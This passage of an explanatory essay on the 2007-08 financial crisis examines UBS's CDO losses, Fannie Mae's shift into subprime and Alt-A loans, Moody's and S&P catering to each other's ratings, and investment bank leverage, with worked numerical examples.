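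From 2007 to the middle of 2008, UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion, including about $21.7 billion on super senior tranches. At the margin in the example, the traders would have needed 217 years to earn back the super senior writedowns.

Most of the remaining losses came from AAA securities that another desk had bought with the bank's spare cash, and from Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund. UBS launched the fund in June 2006 and moved many of its fixed income managers there, according to Risk.net's article *UBS report lists failures in risk management*. The managers who stayed wanted to rebuild the lost skills and catch up with competitors. UBS closed the fund in May 2007, and absorbing its positions distracted senior managers during the last months in which they could have cut the bank's exposure.

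### What UBS's staff believed

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks to earn bonuses, or that risk controllers had recognized the danger and ignored it. Staff relied on the bank's controls, its hedges and the AAA ratings. Their conduct in the second quarter of 2007 supports this finding. The traders kept even more super senior tranches, and at the end of May their managers still forecast considerable growth and argued that it would require higher risk limits.

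However, the regulator had a stake in its own findings. It had supervised UBS throughout, and it acknowledged that supervisors had also failed to see the risks in time. Its view that nobody could have foreseen how the crisis would unfold excused the regulator as well as the bank. The regulator also relied partly on UBS's own inquiry. But it ruled that UBS had violated its legal duty of proper business conduct.

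UBS's risk reports helped keep its senior managers unaware of how much the bank could lose. They left out any position that staff considered fully hedged, although one common hedge covered losses only up to 2 to 4 percent of the position's value. On a $10 billion position, such a hedge would pay at most $400 million, yet the reports would show nothing at risk. UBS also based its estimates of possible losses on five years of fairly steady growth, so they were a poor guide to what it could lose if house prices fell.

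Some people at the bank had better information. UBS's research group published evidence that subprime mortgages were deteriorating and gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but the analysts did not expect AAA securities to be affected. Internal auditors came closer to the problem when they explained the hedge fund's losses to a senior risk committee. They pointed out that losses could quickly wipe out a CDO's lower tranches and expose the top one. The committee asked whether the investment bank had similar positions, but did not get an answer until the crisis had begun.

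There is no sign that UBS's managers set these warnings aside because of their rivals' choices, as they would have in an information cascade. The research did not cast doubt on the AAA tranches, and nobody followed up in time on the auditors' point.

Rivals' conduct did reassure UBS in one way. Late in the boom, the CDO business could continue only while UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the super senior tranches that investors did not want. UBS's fixed income managers saw this willingness as part of the business's success, but it was also a sign that real buyers were scarce. The CDO traders were convinced they could sell or hedge about $50 billion of tranches at short notice, but some of the most likely buyers were banks that already held tens of billions of dollars of the same kind of tranche.

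UBS took some reassurance from its rivals that the business could continue, but its confidence in the tranches themselves came mainly from ratings and models. It also learned selectively from rivals, since it kept expanding after some of them began to cut back in the third quarter of 2006. In its shareholder report, UBS denied any "fundamental flaw" in its objectives but conceded that the way it pursued growth had contributed to its subprime positions, Lanka Business Online reported.

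### Fannie Mae's choice in June 2005

Fannie Mae had private shareholders and a government charter. It bought mortgages from lenders and turned them into securities, charging a fee to guarantee that investors would be paid. Fannie and its closest rival, Freddie Mac, were known as government-sponsored enterprises, or GSEs.

By 2005 Wall Street was buying many loans that Fannie had traditionally avoided. According to figures from Fannie's regulator, reported by Mortgage Daily, 20 percent of new lending that year was subprime and another 12.5 percent was Alt-A. Alt-A loans went to borrowers with better credit, but often without full proof of income. Alt-A lending had nearly doubled in a year.

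Countrywide, the largest American mortgage lender, was Fannie's biggest supplier of loans. For years Fannie had given Countrywide a discount on guarantee fees in return for most of its loans, according to National Mortgage News. But when Countrywide loosened its lending criteria, Fannie would not buy the new loans. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Fannie's share of Countrywide's loans then fell sharply, as did its share of loans across the market.

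In June 2005 Thomas Lund, Fannie's head of single-family lending, told other senior officers that the company faced "two stark choices". It could stay the course, or it could "meet the market where the market is". He listed the dangers he saw in that market:

- Riskier kinds of mortgage were spreading.
- Concern about housing bubbles was growing.
- Borrowers were taking on more risk and more debt.
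- Lenders were engaging in "aggressive risk layering", which means combining several weaknesses in one loan, such as a small down payment and no proof of income.

The presentation also warned that meeting the market would bring "higher credit losses" and "increased exposure to unknown risks", according to the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Holds Hearing on Collapse of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*. Lund doubted that the new loans paid enough for their risk and said Fannie lacked the systems to package them as Wall Street did.

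Keeping its current strategy would protect the quality of Fannie's loans, but it would reduce the company's revenue and market share and weaken its ties with important customers. Daniel Mudd, then chief executive, later described the issue as one of relevance, since a company that lenders no longer needed would be unprofitable.

Lund's cautious option also included speaking out more about the risks. Thomas Lawler, a senior vice president for risk policy at Fannie, had already done so in May, when he told home builders that conditions in many areas resembled those before earlier regional housing busts, according to *Fannie Mae Sees Signs of Housing Market 'Bust'* (Dudley, 2005). Public warnings were in Fannie's commercial interest too, because it would have regained business if other firms had become more careful.

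In July, executives from Citibank, part of Citigroup, told Fannie's board that staying the course was not an option. Citibank was the second-largest seller of mortgages to Fannie, so it stood to gain if Fannie became less selective. Over the next two years, its sales to Fannie grew by more than a quarter, and its sales of interest-only loans, on which borrowers repay none of the original debt for the first few years, more than tripled.

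### How Fannie moved into riskier loans

The June meeting left the question open. Lund told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that the board had accepted his recommendation to stay the course for the time being, while Fannie developed the ability to compete in riskier loans. Internal reports show that Fannie was already buying more of these loans by September. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie Mae Sees Slight Uptick in Market Share* (2005) reported that Fannie officials were still saying in November they would not take greater risks to chase volume.

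Fannie bought $43.17 billion of interest-only loans in 2005, just ahead of Freddie's $43.04 billion, according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSEs End 2005 in Dead-Heat in IO Race*. Both companies also invested heavily in subprime and Alt-A securities issued by others, but Inside Mortgage Finance's *GSEs Shift Gears in 2005* found that they lost ground in the mortgage market.

In January 2006 Robert Levin, then Fannie Mae's chief financial officer, proposed that the company "increase our penetration into subprime", and the board agreed the following month. According to *Highlights from the Cambridge Senior Management Group Offsite* (Friend, 2006), a July memo summarizing a meeting of senior managers, the single-family division planned to say "yes" to customers by buying more subprime and Alt-A loans. Managers also discussed a new system to "buy all loans". In its strategic plan for 2007 to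 2011, published in 2010 among the papers for a Commission hearing, Fannie Mae admitted, "We are not as competitive as we need to be".

Edward Pinto, a former chief credit officer at Fannie, compared its purchases in different years in a presentation published by Brookings (2012):

| Share of Fannie's purchases | 1991 | 2007 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's credit score below 660 | about 2% | 17.9% | 2% |
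| Loan above 90% of the home's value | 5.75% | 20.1% | 3.7% |
| Interest-only | 0% | 15.2% | 1% |
| Alt-A | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |

The categories overlap, and some of the change came before 2005, so the table does not isolate the effect of Fannie's new strategy.

Fannie did not strengthen its controls to match. Its chairman, Stephen Ashley, assured senior staff that the new chief risk officer, Enrico Dallavecchia, had not joined "to be a business dampener". In a July 2007 e-mail, Dallavecchia complained to Mudd that he faced a 16 percent budget cut while management was telling the board that Fannie had the money to support more credit risk. He later told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been tired and upset when he wrote it, and that it was more extreme than his real view.

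### Housing goals

Some critics blame government policy for Fannie's riskier purchases. The Department of Housing and Urban Development set goals for how much of Fannie's business should serve lower-income borrowers and neglected areas, and raised them from 2005. Peter Wallison, a member of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), argued in a dissent from its report that such policies had lowered lending standards. He cited Fannie's review of 25,804 loans made between 1988 and early 1992, in which more than 78 percent of borrowers had put down at least a fifth of the price. Darrell Issa, a Republican congressman, likewise blamed political pressure to promote affordable housing at a House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform hearing, recorded in *The Role of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in the Financial Crisis* (2009).

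Levin said the goals led Fannie to buy some subprime loans and securities it would otherwise have refused, but that most Alt-A loans went to people with high incomes and would not have counted towards the goals. Henry Waxman, who chaired the hearing, attributed the bulk of Fannie's and Freddie's credit losses to Alt-A loans and securities.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission interviewed dozens of Fannie's current and former employees and regulators about the goals, and all but two said that the goals were not the main reason for the riskier purchases. Many pointed to market share and profit. The executives' testimony carries some weight because they would have looked better by saying that the government had forced them to buy the loans.

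### What the two firms took from their rivals

UBS based its revenue target on its rivals' results but misjudged the risk on its own. It decided to match the leaders before it clearly understood what that would involve, and its staff then judged the tranches safe. Since its goals were public, its managers may also have feared for their reputations if UBS stayed behind. But when managers herd to protect their reputations, there is usually some evidence that they had private doubts, and the Swiss investigation found only optimism about the tranches until mid-2007.

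Competitive pressure explains Fannie's first moves better. Lund thought the market was becoming more dangerous but described what Fannie would lose by staying out. The hope of being rescued along with other firms explains little, because the government had strong reasons to save Fannie whether or not other firms failed.

By 2006, however, Fannie's managers had become more confident. The memo Friend circulated described the guarantee fees as "too conservative", because staff had added safety margins several times over, and calculated that Fannie held twice as much capital as its own risk estimates required. A new group under Mark Winer was supposed to correct the fees, but his models showed that Fannie was charging too little to guarantee Alt-A loans. Winer recalled Levin asking him, "Can you show me why you think you're right and everyone else is wrong?"

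This is closer to an information cascade than anything known about Citigroup or UBS, because a senior manager used the market's judgement to dismiss his own firm's evidence. Levin's question was reasonable, since other firms might have known more. Mudd said that Fannie had too little historical data on many loans for its models to be reliable.

But competitors' low fees were weak evidence that the loans were safe. Suppose a competitor knows whether the loans are safe. It always charges a low fee if they are safe, and to keep its customers it also charges a low fee 80 percent of the time if they are not. A firm whose own models put the chance of safety at 30 percent should raise its estimate to only 35 percent after seeing the low fee. Low fees from five such competitors would raise it to 57 percent, but only if each set its fee without regard to the others.

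Todd Hempstead, a senior vice president at Fannie, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that Fannie undercharged to gain market share, so its low fees did not show confidence in the loans. If its competitors were doing the same, the whole market could underprice the risk without any company having judged the loans safe. Winer's account dates from after Fannie's collapse and may be unfair to Levin. Still, a company that must match its competitors' fees to keep its customers has an obvious motive to believe the fees are right.

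If Fannie had mainly been relying on other firms' judgement, it should have become more cautious when they grew frightened. In April 2007, with delinquencies rising, Lund told the board that trouble in the housing market was a chance to win back market share. In another presentation that year, management noted that the extra interest investors demanded on subprime securities was at its highest in years. It wanted to "move quickly while the opportunity is still here" and proposed buying the better-rated securities, on which it expected no losses, and later those rated BBB.

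## How Moody's and Standard and Poor's matched each other's ratings

The AAA ratings that reassured UBS and many other buyers of mortgage securities came mostly from two firms, Moody's and Standard and Poor's (S&P). In 2006 Moody's gave its top grade to $869 billion of mortgage securities, 83 percent of which were later downgraded, according to Phil Angelides at a hearing covered in ThinkAdvisor's *Warren Buffett Testifies at FCIC Hearing* (2010).

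When Moody's and Standard and Poor's both rated a CDO tranche, they nearly always gave it the same grade. They may have reached that grade independently, or one may have followed the other. Both agencies published enough about their methods for economists to estimate what grade each would have given on its own.

### How a CDO got its rating

The arranger of a CDO, usually an investment bank, wanted the AAA tranche to be as large as possible, because AAA bonds pay the least interest. The agency had to judge how much of the pool could default before that tranche lost money. That judgment depended on how likely each bond was to default and on the default correlation, which measures how much defaults tend to occur together.

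Gary Witt, a former managing director in Moody's CDO group, explained the agency's older method in *Statement of Gary Witt* (2010). In his example, a pool holds 100 bonds of $1 million each, every bond has a 5 percent chance of default, and the senior tranche is $70 million. Moody's replaced the 100 related bonds with a smaller number of imaginary bonds that defaulted independently. It called this number the diversity score. If a default wipes out the whole bond, the senior tranche loses money once defaults exceed $30 million:

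| Diversity score | Size of each imaginary bond | Defaults that hurt the senior tranche | Chance of this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $5 million | 7 or more | 1 in 30,000 |
| 10 | $10 million | 4 or more | 1 in 1,000 |
| 7 | $14.3 million | 3 or more | 1 in 270 |

Witt said that a score of 20 would clearly earn the top grade, while a score of 10 would earn a grade two steps lower. For a large pool, the highest possible score is 1 divided by the default correlation. A correlation of 5 percent allows a score of 20, but the 14 percent that Moody's assumed between two subprime bonds allows only about 7. Raising the correlation from 5 to 14 percent makes the senior tranche more than a hundred times as likely to lose money. Yet Witt understood the early correlations to be educated guesses, because very few such bonds had defaulted.

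S&P used a computer simulation to generate many possible futures in which the values of the bonds tended to move together. It then calculated how much of the pool could default in a scenario severe enough to test a AAA rating. If that share was 30 percent, the AAA tranche could make up at most 70 percent of the deal, before S&P considered the timing of payments. Moody's adopted a similar technique for mortgage CDOs in 2005.

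When rating a CDO, both agencies started from the existing ratings of the bonds in its pool. Another part of the agency had judged those bonds, and Eric Kolchinsky, who later ran Moody's business of rating subprime CDOs, described the attitude as "We are not going to question that" in the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Ilya Kolchinsky* (2010). If the mortgage bonds' ratings were too high, the CDO's ratings would be too.

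### Shopping and catering

The arranger chose the agencies and paid them, as AI developers may do with outside evaluators. S&P charged about $500,000 to rate a large CDO. An arranger who disliked an agency's preliminary view could argue with its analysts, or pay a small fee to end the contract, keep the result secret and go to another agency. In *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky* (2010), Kolchinsky recalled being able to refuse only one deal while he ran the business. The banker took that deal to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

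Economists describe two ways that issuers' freedom to choose among rating agencies can inflate ratings. In rating shopping, an issuer collects several opinions and uses the most favourable. In rating catering, an agency loosens its own judgement to match a more lenient competitor.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, model issuers shopping for ratings among agencies that always report honestly. When a security is simple, the agencies give it nearly the same rating, so the issuer gains little by choosing between them. The agencies disagree more about complex securities, so the issuer gains more by shopping.

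Suppose 75 percent of a deal deserves a AAA rating, and two agencies estimate this share with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An issuer who always uses the higher estimate will get a AAA rating on 75.6 percent of the deal on average. If complexity raises the standard deviation to 6 points, the average becomes 78.4 percent, and asking a third agency raises it to 80.1 percent. The published ratings are too generous even though nobody has lied. Investors could correct for this if they knew how many agencies the issuer had asked.

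In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012) drop the assumption that agencies rate honestly. Their agencies weigh the fee for a generous rating against the damage to their reputation if the security fails. Suppose the fee is $500,000 and an agency would lose $50 million in future profits if investors caught it inflating a rating. If the chance of being caught is 2 percent, the expected cost is $1 million, so the agency does better by rating honestly. In a boom, when few securities fail, the chance might be 0.5 percent and the expected cost only $250,000, so the agency inflates the rating. Inflating ratings works only if some investors take them at face value, which the model assumes is more common in good times. Competition makes the problem worse because it makes it easier for issuers to shop for ratings.

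The two theories predict different things. If the agencies rated honestly and issuers shopped for ratings, a deal with two AAA ratings should be safer than a deal with one, because it has met two agencies' standards. An agency's departures from its own model should also be unrelated to its rival's model. If the agencies catered to issuers, the second rating should add little reassurance, and each agency should raise its ratings furthest above its own model's results when its rival was more lenient.

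### What each agency would have decided alone

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) tested these predictions on 2,790 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, with AAA tranches worth $1.8 trillion. Of this AAA debt, 84.7 percent had ratings from both Moody's and S&P. Among tranches that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, both gave AAA to 96.3 percent by value.

The economists then collected the assumptions each agency had used for 716 deals. For the same deal, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by an average of 30.3 percent, and their default correlations by 57.2 percent. These differences could have cancelled out, so the economists ran both sets of assumptions through their copy of S&P's model. The share of the pool that could safely be rated AAA still differed by an average of 6 percentage points. In about 44 percent of the deals it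 differed by more than 5 points, which is as much as a whole junior tranche in many CDOs. Moody's assumptions were more lenient 63 percent of the time.

The agencies used very different assumptions but reached the same ratings by departing from their models. Griffin and colleagues define an adjustment as the actual size of the AAA tranche minus the size that the agency's model supports. An agency may have good reasons to make an adjustment, such as a skilled manager choosing the bonds. But an independent agency has no reason to make larger adjustments just because its competitor's model allows a larger AAA tranche.

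Each agency allowed a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported when the other agency's model supported a larger one. When Moody's model supported a AAA tranche 10 points larger than S&P's model did, S&P went about 7 points beyond its own model. When S&P's model supported the larger tranche by 10 points, Moody's went about 3.5 points beyond its own. These estimates account for the year, the type of deal, its modelled risk and the interest it paid.

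Catering explains less well why S&P's AAA tranches tended to be smaller than S&P's own model allowed when Moody's was the stricter agency, since S&P was in no danger of losing those deals. Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers usually designed deals around Moody's model. If Moody's model supported a AAA tranche of 79 percent and S&P's supported 85 percent, an arranger might set the tranche at 80 percent. S&P would then appear to have adjusted its model's result down by 5 points, though it had only approved the arranger's proposal. In support of this, final tranche sizes were closer on average to Moody's model (6.5 points away) than to S&P's (8.4 points away).

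The estimates for Moody's are also less certain, because the economists had to reconstruct model results that Moody's did not publish. They also left out 449 deals for which Moody's had reported a measure of correlation that did not fit its older method.

### A deal on which the agencies disagree

Suppose an arranger has a $500 million pool. Moody's model supports a AAA tranche of 80 percent, or $400 million, and S&P's supports 70 percent, or $350 million. Suppose also that the next grade down pays one percentage point more interest.

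If S&P insists on its own figure and the arranger accepts it, $50 million of bonds lose their AAA rating and cost an extra $500,000 a year in interest. The arranger could instead drop S&P and sell $400 million of AAA bonds with Moody's rating alone. Investors wanted slightly more interest on deals that only one of the two agencies had rated, about 0.04 percentage points according to Griffin and colleagues. That would cost this arranger $160,000 a year. Dropping S&P is much cheaper than accepting its figure, so the arranger's threat to leave is believable.

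Now suppose S&P moves by the average amount, 7 percentage points, and the arranger settles for a AAA tranche of 77 percent, or $385 million. Investors see a AAA rating from both agencies, though S&P has approved $35 million more than its model supports. If the pool then loses 28 percent of its value, $360 million remains. That would have repaid a $350 million tranche in full, but the holders of the $385 million tranche lose $25 million.

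### Why deals with two ratings did worse

Deals rated by only one of the two agencies did better on several measures than deals rated by both. Their odds of an event of default, which is a breach of conditions set out in the CDO's documents, were about a third as high. If issuers had been shopping among honest agencies for the best rating, deals with only one rating would have done worse.

Griffin and colleagues suggest that arrangers of marginal deals worked harder to get both ratings, or aimed those deals at less sophisticated investors. Both explanations depend on the second rating being easy to get. Buyers who relied on ratings would pay more for a deal with two, and the lower interest was worth about $1.5 million on a typical deal, three times S&P's fee. Arrangers of weak deals had the most to gain from a second rating, and the second agency did not screen those deals out.

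Only 498 of the 2,790 deals had a rating from just one of the two agencies, and those deals may have differed from the others in ways the data do not show. The gap in events of default appears mainly among deals from 2006 and 2007. The paper's appendix shows no clear difference between the two groups in how often a AAA tranche ended up in default or close to it.

Benmelech and Dlugosz found the reverse in *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009). In their data, securities with only one rating were downgraded more often, which suggests shopping. But they studied the bonds inside CDOs rather than the CDOs' own tranches, and their data ended in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Shopping may well have affected some of those bonds. Catering is also hard to imagine without shopping, since an agency has no reason to match a rival unless the issuer can switch agencies.

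### The return of the old disagreement

The strongest evidence that S&P's upward adjustments were mistakes is that both agencies later downgraded the deals with large adjustments more severely. If S&P had gone beyond its model because it knew something good about a deal, that deal should have done no worse than its model rating implied. An adjustment one standard deviation larger raised the odds of a further S&P downgrade by 93 percent in the basic calculation. For Moody's, the increase was between 32 and 42 percent.

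The agencies' original disagreement also reappeared in their later downgrades. Where S&P had used more pessimistic assumptions than Moody's, it tended to downgrade the deal more than Moody's did. S&P had much less to lose by acting on its own assumptions once the arranger had sold the bonds. This pattern is weaker, since it explains little of the variation in downgrades and is not statistically significant in one version of the test. It may also have been partly mechanical if the staff who monitored old deals simply reran S&P's usual model. Even so, it suggests that S&P never adopted Moody's view of the bonds.

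Monitoring staff seem to have been stricter in general. In *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, Griffin and Tang found that the department assigning new ratings used more lenient assumptions than the department monitoring existing deals at the same agency. A deal's asset pool could change between the two assessments, so the gap may not have come only from the wish to win business.

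Investors had little chance of spotting this when they bought. Griffin and colleagues found that buyers did not receive more interest on deals with larger adjustments or where the agencies' assumptions differed more.

### What staff wrote about lost deals

Some of the analysts' e-mails show what they were thinking, which statistics cannot. The e-mails appear in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a collection of exhibits from a hearing on the agencies. In May 2004, an S&P employee wrote that S&P had lost a huge mortgage deal to Moody's because of its criteria, and worried about the effect on future deals. That August, another wrote that staff were meeting to discuss adjusting the criteria for property CDOs "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

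In a more damaging S&P e-mail from March 2005, the writer complained that S&P could have released a new mortgage model months earlier if staff had not needed to "massage" the figures for subprime and Alt-A loans to protect its market share. The writer also said that staff had known for some time that some requirements for lower-rated bonds were too lax. This shows that people at S&P were holding back their own evidence for commercial reasons more than two years before the losses.

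One S&P employee objected to this in June 2005, arguing that the agency should tell bankers its criteria were not negotiable, and that bending them to win a deal put "the entire S&P franchise at risk". Because the subcommittee chose these e-mails from a much larger record, they cannot show how common either attitude was, but they do show that the pressure was real and that some staff understood the danger.

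Moody's closely tracked its market share against its rivals. In 2003 its derivatives group, which rated CDOs, aimed for 95 percent of the market and reached 96 percent. In October 2007, as the CDO market was collapsing, an employee asked whether a fall in its share of deals from above 98 percent to 94 percent was a reason for concern.

Kolchinsky said that managers had to explain every deal they missed. He testified that in October 2006 Moody's had a new method ready that would have limited CDOs' holdings of an index of subprime bonds, but did not publish it because of concerns about market share. He had seen a different culture in 2000, when he advised against rating a CDO of telecom loans. His managers praised his work, although Moody's lost a lucrative deal.

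Mark Froeba, a former senior vice president at Moody's, described a similar change in *Testimony of Mark Froeba* (2010). Between 1997, when he joined, and his departure ten years later, analysts' greatest fear changed from getting a rating wrong to losing business. He said that wherever market share was at stake, "Moody's best answer could never be much better than its competitors' worst answers," even though no manager ordered analysts to lower standards.

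Both men had reasons to be critical of Moody's. The agency moved Kolchinsky out of the CDO group after he warned that it was about to rate new deals using mortgage ratings it knew were wrong, and Froeba had joined a firm that advised on CDOs. But Kolchinsky did not criticize Moody's on every point. He told investigators that he did not recall any discussion of market share when CDO models were chosen during his first period at the agency, which ended in 2004.

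### The October 2007 memo

The frankest account is an internal Moody's memo, *Credit Policy issues at Moody's suggested by the subprime/liquidity crisis*. It was attached to an e-mail of 21 October 2007 that carries the name of Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive. The Senate subcommittee attributed the memo to Moody's chief risk officer.

According to the document, investors take years to find out whether a rating was good, so agencies tend to compete on price and service. Moody's could tolerate that. The "real problem" was that in some sectors the market "actually penalizes quality", because issuers hire the agency that demands the least protection for the highest rating. The document contained a warning that such competition could endanger the whole financial system if left unchecked.

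Moody's had mostly left its managers to deal with this themselves. The author recalled setting them targets for both market share and quality, with little advice on how to meet both. One of the agency's safeguards was to have committees assign ratings, so that no single analyst could give in to a banker. But the author admitted that whole committees and departments could be swayed by market share, and that the published methods left them plenty of discretion. Moody's planned to stop anyone with a market-share target from chairing a rating committee, but the author did not expect this to solve the problem.

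The memo also describes a mistake that Moody's could have made even without competitors. The company had rated mortgage securities successfully for 24 years. House prices were rising, upgrades far outnumbered downgrades, and the deals seemed to have more protection than they needed. The author wrote that organizations often take such a record as proof of their skill when it may be "a run of good luck".

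By October 2007 the author knew that many ratings had failed, so the memo does not prove that managers understood all this earlier. But the memo was internal, and in it the author admitted more than Moody's had any reason to admit in public.

### Fitch's entry and the agencies' defence

If matching was a response to competition, a stronger third agency should have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied ordinary corporate bonds as Fitch, the third-largest agency, gained market share. According to Griffin and colleagues, their main result was that competition from Fitch inflated Moody's and S&P's ratings, which lowered their quality. Becker and Milbourn found no support for ratings shopping as the explanation.

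Corporate bonds are much simpler than CDOs, and agencies had far more experience rating them. If competition weakened standards even for corporate bonds, CDO ratings were probably more vulnerable to it. Vink, Nawas and van Breemen (2019) studied CDOs made of leveraged loans and found that, before 2007, the more complex ones were more likely to have two ratings and to show signs of catering.

In the agencies' defense, Witt testified that his instructions were to get the rating right first and maximize profit second. He said he could lose business as long as he could explain why Moody's was right and its competitors were wrong. He also pointed out that Moody's published its CDO methods, so outsiders could see when it departed from them, and that almost every large firm in the market had misjudged the housing bubble.

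His best example concerned bonds backed by commercial property. Early in the crisis, Moody's raised its standards for these bonds although its managers expected to lose business. As Witt remembered it, the agency's market share fell from 75 to 25 percent. This shows that Moody's could put accuracy ahead of revenue, but also that higher standards could lose it business even after the crisis had begun, when investors had every reason to want stricter ratings.

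Competition did not always pull standards down to the lowest level. As Witt understood it, S&P was using outdated interest-rate assumptions in 2004 and early 2005 that made its ratings of riskier mortgage bonds higher than Moody's. Moody's lost business in those bonds for a time but did not raise its ratings to match. After some criticism, S&P updated its assumptions in mid-2005, which brought its ratings closer to Moody's, and Moody's regained market share.

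### Why matching was not learning

S&P could reasonably have learned from Moody's. If it thought Moody's had better data on a type of bond, moving partway towards Moody's rating would have made its own more accurate. In an information cascade, S&P would have gone further and ignored its own evidence because it trusted Moody's judgement more.

The evidence points to competitive pressure rather than learning. An agency that had learned something would have changed its published assumptions, as S&P did with interest rates in 2005, instead of departing from its model one deal at a time. If the adjustments had reflected learning, the adjusted deals should also have performed better than they did. The S&P staff who wrote about lost deals worried that Moody's would take their business, and did not suggest that Moody's knew more about mortgages.

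Matching explains only part of the failure. After allowing for the timing of payments, S&P's AAA tranches were on average 3.4 points larger than its model supported, and Moody's were 2.1 points larger. Shrinking the tranches to the sizes the models supported would not have saved many of the CDOs that collapsed. The largest error was in the mortgage bond ratings that both agencies fed into their CDO models. In Witt's example with a diversity score of 10, raising each bond's chance of default from 5 to 30 percent raises the senior tranche's chance of a loss from 0.1 to 35 percent.

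Some of that error was an honest misjudgement of house prices, which most of the market shared. But the S&P e-mail about massaging the numbers concerned the mortgage model, so competition had affected the mortgage ratings too. Griffin and colleagues took those ratings as given, so their estimates leave out this effect. The full effect of matching was probably larger than a few points of each CDO, but nobody has measured it in this case.

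Matching ratings harmed investors who took the second rating as independent evidence. Suppose half of all deals deserve AAA, and each agency always gives AAA to a deserving deal but mistakenly gives it to 20 percent of the others. One AAA rating raises the chance that a deal deserves the grade to 83 percent. If the second agency decides independently, a second AAA raises it to 96 percent. If the second agency matches the first, the chance stays at 83 percent, and an investor who accepted a lower return for the second rating gets no extra assurance.

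## Bank leverage: copying, expected rescue or the same mistake

Because Moody's and S&P published their rating methods, economists could estimate what each agency would have decided alone. They have no such formula for how much a bank would have borrowed if its rivals had borrowed less. The evidence on leverage comes from balance sheets and from statistical studies of whether banks move together more than their circumstances would explain.

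### How much the investment banks borrowed

In a 2009 report, GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, divided the combined assets of the five big investment banks by their combined equity (shareholders' capital). It did the same for five bank holding companies (owners of ordinary deposit-taking banks): Bank of America, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Wachovia and Wells Fargo. The table adds to these ratios the fall in asset values that would wipe out the equity.

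| Year | Investment banks: assets to equity | Fall that wipes out equity | Bank holding companies: assets to equity | Fall that wipes out equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 21.1 | 4.7% | 13.7 | 7.3% |
| 2004 | 24.0 | 4.2% | 11.7 | 8.5% |
| 2005 | 24.8 | 4.0% | 12.2 | 8.2% |
| 2006 | 25.8 | 3.9% | 12.1 | 8.3% |
| 2007 | 30.5 | 3.3% | 13.4 | 7.5% |

From 2003 to 2007 the investment banks' assets grew from $2.03 trillion to $4.27 trillion, while their equity grew only from $96 billion to $140 billion. The banks added about $51 of assets for each dollar of equity they added. In 2007 alone their assets grew by more than $600 billion while their equity shrank slightly.

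A 1 percent fall in asset values in 2007 would have cost these five firms about $43 billion, or 31 percent of their equity, and raised their leverage from 30.5 to 43.5. To bring it back to 30.5 without raising new capital, they would have had to sell almost $1.3 trillion of assets, about 30 percent of their total. Sales on that scale would have pushed prices down further. The same 1 percent fall would have cost the bank holding companies 13 percent of their equity.

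Leverage at individual firms was a little higher than the group's. According to Banker & Tradesman's *investment banks may face higher capital rules*, Lehman Brothers' ratio rose from 26.2 in November 2006 to 31.7, and Morgan Stanley's reached 32.6.

The leverage ratio is a crude measure because it treats a government bond and a CDO tranche as equally risky and leaves out off-balance-sheet commitments. Citigroup belonged to the group whose leverage hardly moved, but commitments such as its liquidity puts add nothing to the ratio until the bank has to pay. Leverage of about 30 was also not new. The five investment banks had a ratio of 28.6 in 1998 and reduced it over the next five years.

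### Rising together without watching each other

GAO reviewed research that explains the rise in leverage without copying. Securities firms set the size of their balance sheets according to how risky their holdings appear, and holdings appear least risky during a boom. Suppose a firm is willing to lose at most a quarter of its equity in a bad year. If it estimates that a bad year would cost 1.25 percent of its assets, it can run leverage of 20. After a few calm years the estimate might drop to 0.8 percent, and the same rule then permits leverage of 31. Five firms that apply similar rules to the same market prices will expand at the same time, even if none of them looks at the others.

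Rising prices have a similar effect. A firm with $100 billion of assets and $4 billion of equity has leverage of 25. If its assets gain 1 percent, its equity grows to $5 billion and its leverage drops to about 20. To return to 25, it has to borrow $24 billion and buy more assets. Its purchases help push prices up, which lets other firms borrow more. Firms can therefore raise one another's leverage through market prices without learning from one another or fearing for their market share.

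The contrast between the two groups in the table fits this explanation. Investment banks revalue most of their holdings at market prices, while ordinary banks carry most loans at close to their original value, so a boom raises their equity less. If copying had driven leverage up, some of the increase should have spread to the bank holding companies, which competed with the investment banks in many of the same markets. But capital rules may have limited their leverage, so the contrast doesn't rule out copying. A memo in which a firm defended its leverage by pointing to its rivals' would be far better evidence of copying than five leverage ratios rising together.

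### Why copying is hard to detect

Statistical studies of copying run into what the economist Charles Manski called the reflection problem. If a bank responds to its rivals, they are probably responding to it as well, and all of them are responding to the same economy.

Suppose two similar banks each increase their short-term borrowing by an amount *s* because of market conditions, plus a fraction *b* of whatever the other bank adds. If each adds *x* in total, then *x* = *s* + *bx*, so *x* = *s* / (1 − *b*). If market conditions alone would lead each bank to borrow another $1 billion, and each matches half of the other's increase, then each adds $2 billion. But each would also add $2 billion if market conditions alone led it to borrow that much and it ignored the other bank.

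An outsider who sees only the two increases cannot tell these cases apart. But a regulator who stops one bank from borrowing more halves the other's increase if the banks are copying, and leaves it unchanged if they are acting independently.

Economists try to get around this with an instrument, something that changes the rivals' choices and affects the bank only through those choices. If the bank's choices also change, it is probably responding to its rivals. This inference is unreliable if the instrument affects the bank in some other way.

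### Studies of how banks funded themselves

Most of this research concerns liquidity risk, the danger that a bank cannot replace short-term loans when they fall due. Liquidity risk is closely related to leverage because the investment banks funded much of their growth with overnight borrowing.

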